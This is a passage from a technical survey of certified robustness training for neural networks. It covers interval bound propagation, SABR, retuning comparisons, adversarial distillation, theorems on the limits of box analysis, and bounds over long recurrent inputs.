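The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If we move the first layer's weights along a straight line, the IBP bound changes piecewise linearly. In CROWN and DeepZ, the upper line of each uncertain ReLU has slope q/(p + q), where −p and q are limits that depend on the weights. Passing such ratios through later layers gives a ratio of polynomials. With two hidden layers of 100 units, Jovanović and colleagues' formula allows a degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

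The five bounds differ in several ways at once, so the table alone can't show which property matters. To isolate the effect of discontinuity, Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every interval before a ReLU by 1 on each side, and certified accuracy after training was 80.0%. They then widened the intervals by smaller amounts that jump as the limits change, which makes the bounds strictly tighter than in the first version but the loss discontinuous. Certified accuracy was 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with 1,000 times as many. A tighter bound can therefore help despite some discontinuity, but enough discontinuity outweighs the gain.

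Jovanović and colleagues also modified the standard bounds to repair one property at a time. This often worsened another property, and none of the modified bounds outperformed IBP. The paradox has exceptions. On the clothing images of FashionMNIST, CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% with a fully connected network, slightly more than IBP's 40.4%.

### SABR

SABR, the method from *Certified Training*, keeps boxes for their well-behaved loss but makes them smaller. A developer chooses a ratio λ between 0 and 1. For each training image, the program then does the following:

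- It runs PGD to find an allowed input with a high loss.
- It moves this input, if necessary, until it lies within (1 − λ)ε of the original in every coordinate.
- It draws a box of radius λε around the result, which fits inside the full perturbation box.
- It propagates the small box with IBP and trains on the worst-case loss.

Suppose a pixel has value 0.5, ε is 0.1 and λ is 0.4. If PGD moves the pixel to 0.6, the program moves it back to 0.56 and propagates the interval from 0.52 to 0.60. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary IBP training, and letting λ approach 0 gives adversarial training.

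The small box leaves out most of the allowed inputs, so the training loss is no longer an upper bound on the true worst case. This doesn't weaken the certificates, because the verifier checks the full box after training.

Shrinking the input box shrinks the final box by an even larger factor. According to *Certified Training*, most linear layers multiply the box radius by 10 to 100. In trained networks, more ReLUs are off than on, and a wider box switches more of them on. Under a simple model of this imbalance, doubling the radius before a ReLU layer more than doubles the average radius after it.

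The table compares SABR with the IBP results available at the time. A complete verifier certified the SABR networks.

| Dataset and radius | Clean, IBP | Certified, IBP | Clean, SABR | Certified, SABR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.84% | 97.95% | 99.23% | 98.22% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 97.67% | 93.10% | 98.75% | 93.40% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 66.84% | 52.85% | 79.24% | 62.84% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 48.94% | 34.97% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
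| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 25.92% | 17.87% | 28.85% | 20.46% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, SABR gained about 12 points of clean accuracy and 10 points of certified accuracy. At 8/255, it gained 3.44 points of clean accuracy but almost no certified accuracy.

These gains depend on computationally intensive verification. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the SABR network for 2/255 and certified it with linear relaxation alone, they got a certified accuracy of 46.29%, far below the published 62.84%. At 8/255 the gap was much smaller, 34.47% against 35.13%. Mao and colleagues found that tightness depends mainly on the size of the propagated box, λε, so training with a small λ at a small radius leaves the network's boxes loose.

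### What better tuning changed

Methods such as SABR have a setting that trades clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report results for only one value of that setting. Kaulen and colleagues argue that this makes rankings unreliable, so they compare whole trade-off curves instead. A network belongs on the curve if no other network improves one of the two accuracies without lowering the other.

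The study tested IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. For each method and benchmark, an automatic search tried 300 configurations in three runs, varying settings such as the learning rate, training radius, ramp-up length and loss weights. During the search, IBP and linear relaxation gave a quick estimate of certified accuracy. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN then checked a selection of the best networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

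The table compares the earlier figures from *CTBENCH* with those for configurations that Kaulen and colleagues selected. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | *CTBENCH* | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
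| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
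| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

Retuning changed several rankings. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR had certified fewer images than CROWN-IBP but certified about five points more after retuning. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP now trailed SABR by 3.5 points instead of 6.5. At both small radii, the combined curve consists only of SABR and MTL-IBP networks. SABR has the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy.

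At 8/255 all four methods contribute to the combined curve, the differences are small, and IBP is still competitive with newer methods. Kaulen and colleagues recommend IBP for high clean accuracy, and SABR or MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. Among the selected configurations in the table, however, IBP has the highest certified accuracy and SABR the highest clean accuracy. The full curves contain more networks than the table, but certified accuracies such as 35.35% and 35.27% are too close to rank, since retraining with different random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 points.

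Part of the improvement came from restoring settings that later papers had dropped. IBP and CROWN-IBP improved when training gave more weight to the ordinary loss, as it did in Gowal and colleagues' original work.

All these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this field usually tune on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, the CIFAR-10 curves were almost always worse. Some of that drop could come from training on fewer images, since they held out a fifth of the training set.

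### Adversarial distillation

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, try to preserve accuracy by training with a teacher. The teacher is a network of the same architecture that has already had PGD training, so it is accurate and resists attacks but is almost impossible to certify. Their method, AD-CERT, trains a second network, the student, on the loss

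(1 − α) KL(teacher on x, student on x′) + α (IBP loss of the student),

where x is the unaltered image, x′ is an adversarial example that PGD finds for the student, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of class probabilities is from another. MTL-IBP has the same form but uses the correct label in place of the teacher's probabilities.

With a plain label, the adversarial loss always falls as the correct class's lead grows. With a teacher's probabilities as the target, the loss is lowest at a finite lead. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and another class 0.1, the student's best lead over that class is ln 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

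They report the highest certified accuracy among ReLU networks on every benchmark they tested, but they compare against figures from *CTBENCH* and the original papers. The table shows their results beside the highest certified accuracy that Kaulen and colleagues list for each benchmark. Each entry again gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | AD-CERT | Best retuned method |
|---|---|---|
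| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 98.85% / 93.98% | IBP, 98.52% / 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.08% | MTL-IBP, 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 53.69% / 35.84% | IBP, 50.98% / 35.35% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 40.06% / 28.19% | MTL-IBP, 39.75% / 30.67% |

AD-CERT still leads by about half a point on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet the retuned MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy is 2.48 points higher at nearly the same clean accuracy. AD-CERT might improve with equally thorough tuning.

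Tuning also affects the comparison with CC-DIST, a method that trains the student to imitate the teacher's hidden features instead of its probabilities. With the same teacher and settings for both, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.20% at 2/255 and CC-DIST reached 59.80%. But those settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST reached 64.60% in its own paper.

Comparing teacher and student shows what certifiability costs. Accuracy under attack here refers to AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks.

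| CIFAR-10 radius | Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At 8/255, the student loses almost 20 points of clean accuracy but only about five points of accuracy under attack. Its accuracy under attack at this radius is less than one point above its certified accuracy, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by less than one point, and any larger gain would require a more robust network.

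### Whether the difference test still matters after training

The gain from the difference test is twice the sum of min(|w_ti|, |w_ji|) r_i over the hidden units where the two classes' weights share a sign. If training makes the weights and radii small, the gain should shrink too. Shrinking the weights does not by itself affect certificates, because halving every weight and bias in the last layer halves both D_j and S_j without changing their signs.

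Smaller radii can let the separate-score test certify more inputs. In the two-class example, the correct class leads by 2.5 at the centre of the hidden box. The separate-score test deducts 4 for the perturbation and the difference test deducts 1, so only the difference test certifies the input. If training halves the radii without moving the centre, the deductions fall to 2 and 0.5, and both tests certify it.

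Indirect evidence suggests that this happens in practice. *Certified Training* reports that, over the full perturbation box at 2/255, only 1.18% of ReLUs could switch on or off in an IBP-trained network, compared with 65.5% in a PGD-trained one. Boxes, linear relaxation and a complete verifier also certified similar numbers of images on IBP-trained networks. However, that comparison used bounds on the score differences, so it shows only that little looseness remains in the hidden layers. Gowal and colleagues' ablation of merging doesn't settle the question either, because it evaluates every network with the merged bound.

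There is also reason to expect the gain to persist. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* computes the training loss from the merged bound, which does not penalize weight that all the classes share. Melis and colleagues instead define the worst-case difference using separate score limits, which does penalize shared weight.

The two tests can disagree even when the boxes around the scores are exact. In a two-layer linear network with no zero weights and a tightness of 1, the weights of any two classes have either the same sign on every hidden unit or opposite signs on all of them. Ten classes therefore form at most two groups with matching signs, so at least 20 of the 45 pairs of classes match on every unit. For those pairs, every hidden unit adds to the loss from bounding the scores separately.

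None of these training papers reports how many of a trained network's certified images would no longer be certified under the separate-score test. Jafarpour and colleagues applied both tests to the same hidden boxes, but on an implicit network without robustness training. Measuring this loss would take little computation, since it only requires propagating boxes once through networks trained with PGD, SABR and both forms of IBP, and counting the images for which every D_j is positive but some S_j is not.

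## Theorems on what box analysis can certify

IBP training gives up accuracy to get tight boxes, but networks that are both accurate and certifiable with boxes do exist. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function, there is a ReLU network that closely approximates it and has nearly exact box bounds. Two years later, they proved that for some very simple tasks, no ReLU network has box bounds tight enough to certify every radius at which the network is robust.

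### Networks with nearly exact bounds

The 2019 theorem applies to any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0. It guarantees that there is a single ReLU network for which box propagation gives bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box of inputs in the region.

Box bounds depend on how a network computes a function, so networks that compute the same function can have different bounds. Baader and colleagues show two networks for a function that falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Over that interval, box propagation bounds the output of one network between 0 and 1, which is exact, and the output of the other between 0 and 1.5.

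The proof builds the network in four steps:

- Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2.
- Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points.
- For each slice, take the grid rectangles on which f lies above the slice. Give each rectangle a small subnetwork, called a bump, that outputs 1 on the rectangle and falls to 0 before the next grid points. Add the bumps and clip the sum at 1.
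- Multiply each slice's output by δ/2, add the results, and add the minimum of f.

Clipping keeps every slice's box bounds between 0 and 1. If f stays well above a slice throughout an input box, one bump covers the whole box, so the slice's output is exactly 1. If f stays well below the slice, every bump is exactly 0. f crosses most of the slices in between, so bounds of 0 and 1 are correct for them. The bounds lose precision only in the few slices next to the minimum and maximum of f on the box.

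Baader and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = −x³ + 3x, five slices and δ = 1.6. For x between −1 and 1, f ranges from −2 to 2, and the box bounds on the network's output are −2 and 1.2. The upper bound can fall below the maximum of f because the network only approximates f.

### Why the construction is impractical

The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image already gives 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to other activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh. They also reduced the number of ReLUs in each bump from 10m − 3 to 4m + 2, where m is the number of inputs, but the number of bumps still grows exponentially with m.

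Wang and colleagues also proved that no efficient construction exists unless P = NP. They consider the problem of finding, to within δ, the minimum and maximum of a network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If δ is at least 1/2, answering 1/2 for both always works. For any smaller δ the problem is NP-hard, because a network can encode a logical formula so that its maximum is high if some assignment of the variables satisfies the formula and low otherwise. If we could quickly build a second network with nearly exact box bounds, propagating one box through it would solve the problem.

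This is a worst-case result, so suitable networks for photographs may be easier to find. Baader and colleagues don't offer a training method. They write that if training fails to find a suitable network, either the network was too small or the optimizer was unsuccessful.

### Which function to approximate

Baader and colleagues conclude that for any trained network, there is an equally accurate one that box analysis can certify as well as a complete verifier can certify the original. Their classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the conclusion depends on which functions the new network approximates.

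Copying the original scores isn't enough for box analysis to certify the classifier. In the two-class example, the true score ranges of 3 to 7.5 and 1 to 4.5 overlap, so nearly exact limits overlap too. The difference test doesn't help because the proof builds a separate network for each score. No hidden unit has a nonzero weight in both scores, so the loss formula gives zero.

We can instead have each new score approximate a class's lead over its strongest rival. This lead is positive only for the winning class, so the decisions stay the same up to the approximation error. In the example, the lead of class 1 ranges from 1.5 to 3.5 and that of class 2 from −3.5 to −1.5. With δ = 0.5, the first new score is at least 1 and the second at most −1, so even the separate-score test certifies the input. With more classes, if class t always wins by at least some amount m, its lead is at least m and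 every other class's lead is at most −m, so the test certifies the input for any δ below m.

On a computer, the bounds can even be exact. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that for any function, continuous or not, some floating-point network has box limits equal to the minimum and maximum of the rounded function on every box with coordinates between −1 and 1. This is possible because there are only finitely many floating-point inputs. So if a highest-score classifier is robust at a set of points, some network makes the same predictions at those points and passes the separate-score test at all of them. The construction uses a bump for every box of floating-point numbers on which the function reaches a given level, so it is no more practical than the earlier ones.

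### Where exact bounds are impossible

With real numbers, box propagation cannot give exact bounds even for |x|. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −0.5 and 0.5, each term lies between 0 and 0.5, so box propagation gives an upper bound of 1, although the true maximum is 0.5.

No other ReLU network avoids the problem entirely. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that if a network gives the same output at two different inputs, then some box strictly inside the one they span has that output within its box bounds. For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the inputs −1 and 1 both give 1. The two terms are 1 and 0 at x = 1, and 0 and 1 at x = −1. The midpoint of these pairs, 0.5 and 0.5, also sums to 1, so the bound reaches 1 whenever the box around the terms contains that midpoint. Mirman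 and colleagues carry this argument back through every operation in a network. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, describe the same limitation for some convex piecewise linear functions of one variable.

Consider a classifier on three points, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class, where the sign of a single output decides the class. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at all three for every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that there is no ReLU network, of any depth or shape, for which box propagation certifies all three points at every radius below 1.

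If a network did, its output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. By the theorem, the output bounds for some box strictly between −1 and 1 would include 0. A box around the middle point with a radius below 1 can contain this one, so its output bounds would also include 0, and box propagation would fail to certify the middle point at that radius.

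The following networks come as close as we like. For any s of at least 1, let

f(x) = 1 − s ReLU(x − 1 + 1/s) − s ReLU(−x − 1 + 1/s).

All of them change sign at exactly −1 and 1. Box analysis certifies the outer points at every radius below 1, but it certifies the middle point only at radii below 1 − 1/(2s).

| s | True robust radius at 0 | Radius that boxes certify at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
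| 10 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.995 |

The two theorems don't contradict each other because the network can depend on the radius. For any radius below 1, we can find a network that boxes certify at that radius, but no single network can be certified this way at every radius below 1. As the radius approaches 1, the lowest output over the middle box approaches 0, so the tolerance δ must keep shrinking, and each smaller δ may need a new network.

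This limit also applies to the difference test, because merging the subtraction of two scores into the last layer gives another ReLU network with one output, which the theorem covers.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (2022), the published version of the paper, Mirman and colleagues call the result a paradox because every dataset has a robust classifier, but some have none that boxes can prove robust. The 2021 version also presents the result as an explanation for the low accuracy of certified networks, but this doesn't follow. Researchers measure certified accuracy at a fixed radius, and the theorem rules out nothing at any fixed radius below half the spacing between classes. Network size and training difficulty are more likely explanations.

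### Networks with one hidden layer

A second result by Mirman and colleagues holds at a fixed radius, but only for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The data are points on a line, spaced 2 apart, with alternating classes, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For any radius 0 < α ≤ 1, if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, box analysis cannot certify all of them.

For α = 1/2, the formula requires nine points, but a direct argument works with seven. These are −6, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6, with outputs that alternate between 1 and −1, starting with 1 at −6.

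Between −4 and −2 the output rises by 2, so its slope is at least 1 somewhere. Between −2 and 0 it falls by 2, so its slope is at most −1 somewhere. Only hidden units with negative output weights can bend the graph downwards, so around −2 they must lower the slope by at least 2 in total. The same happens around 2, so the total reduction in slope is at least 4.

Once a ReLU switches on, it stays active for all inputs to one side of that point. Each of these units is therefore active at either −6 or 6, and at one of those two points the active units account for at least 2 of the total. Box propagation assumes the worst case for each active unit, which lowers the bound by at least 2α. The lower bound at that point is then at most 1 − 2α, which is 0 for α = 1/2, so the certificate fails.

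The network could still be robust. Mirman and colleagues show that, for any set of labelled points on a line, some network with one hidden layer is robust at every radius below half the smallest distance between points.

The theorem depends on the requirement that the outputs be exactly 1 or −1, which the paper's abstract leaves out. Without it, six hidden units can certify all seven points at any chosen radius below 1. One unit switches on midway between each pair of neighbouring points, with a weight large enough to outweigh all the earlier units. The outputs grow rapidly from left to right, and at every point the last unit to switch on determines the sign, even in the worst case. A deeper network can avoid such large outputs by clipping them, as the construction by Baader and colleagues does.

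### Box bounds over long inputs

A network that reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time applies the same layers at each step, so a small excess in the box can grow with the length of the text. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* studies when this happens in recurrent layers, which keep a state vector and update it at each token. Whether the excess grows depends on how the layer computes the new state from the old one.

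| State update | Examples | Effect on the box |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each coordinate by its own factor between 0 and 1 | Mamba, minGRU | No extra looseness from step to step |
| Rotate pairs of coordinates while shrinking them | State-space models with complex factors | Can grow without limit |
| Use gates that depend on the previous state | LSTM, GRU | Can grow even while the true range shrinks |

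In the simplest case of the first kind, each state coordinate follows h_t = a h_{t−1} + u_t, where t now counts tokens. If a = 0.9 and the new term u_t has radius 0.01, the box radius never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, which is also the limit of the true range's radius. In Mamba and minGRU, a depends on the input. Boxes then add no looseness over time beyond that from computing the boxes for a and u at each step.

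Rotation causes the same trouble as cancelling paths in a deep linear network. In one of the paper's examples, each step multiplies a two-coordinate state by 0.6 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). This multiplies the length of every vector by 0.85, but box propagation drops the minus sign and so multiplies the radius by 1.2. If the input can change by ε at each step, the state stays within 4.7ε of zero, but the box's radius reaches about 23,000ε after 50 steps. A disk around the pair of coordinates avoids this growth because rotating a disk doesn't change its shape.

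The paper measures looseness with a ratio, R. This is the drop in the box bound on the predicted class's margin under a perturbation, divided by the drop estimated from the margin's gradient. The estimate is accurate for very small perturbations. R is close to 1 when boxes are exact at small ε, and 1/R is a version of propagation tightness for the margin.

The experiments test small two-layer networks on film reviews, with neutral text placed before each review. For ten networks of the first kind, the median R changed by a factor of only 0.69 to 1.06 as this text grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens. The bounds were still very loose after ordinary training, with R between 508 and 178,000. Certified training reduced R to about 2.

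For two networks with complex factors, R averaged 4.8 × 10^65 even without added text. With disks, R stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length. In the LSTM and GRU networks, the certified radius for perturbing a token 16 steps before the end was at most 0.00012 times the radius for the last token. Boxes certified nothing for tokens 128 or more steps before the end.

These certificates use the separate-score test. Subtracting the scores first could add some certificates, but it cannot shrink a state box that is already too large.

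A bounded box may still be too wide to certify much. At ε = 10^−8, the networks of the first kind had certificates for 84% to 93.5% of reviews in the limit of infinitely long preceding text. A stricter certificate, which holds however many times a given passage is repeated, covered at most 0.5% of reviews.

Training can raise that share, but training on short inputs alone may not, because a Mamba or minGRU network can reduce its loss by making some state coordinates respond more slowly. The boxes for those coordinates then stay small over a short text but reach full width over a long one. To prevent this, the paper adds the bound for any number of repetitions to the training loss and limits each coordinate's memory to about 512 tokens. Against synonym substitutions, minGRU networks trained this way had a clean accuracy of 83.7%, and 72.2% of reviews had certificates for any number of repetitions.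 However, after 4,096 tokens of neutral text following a review, these networks retained no detectable information about the review.
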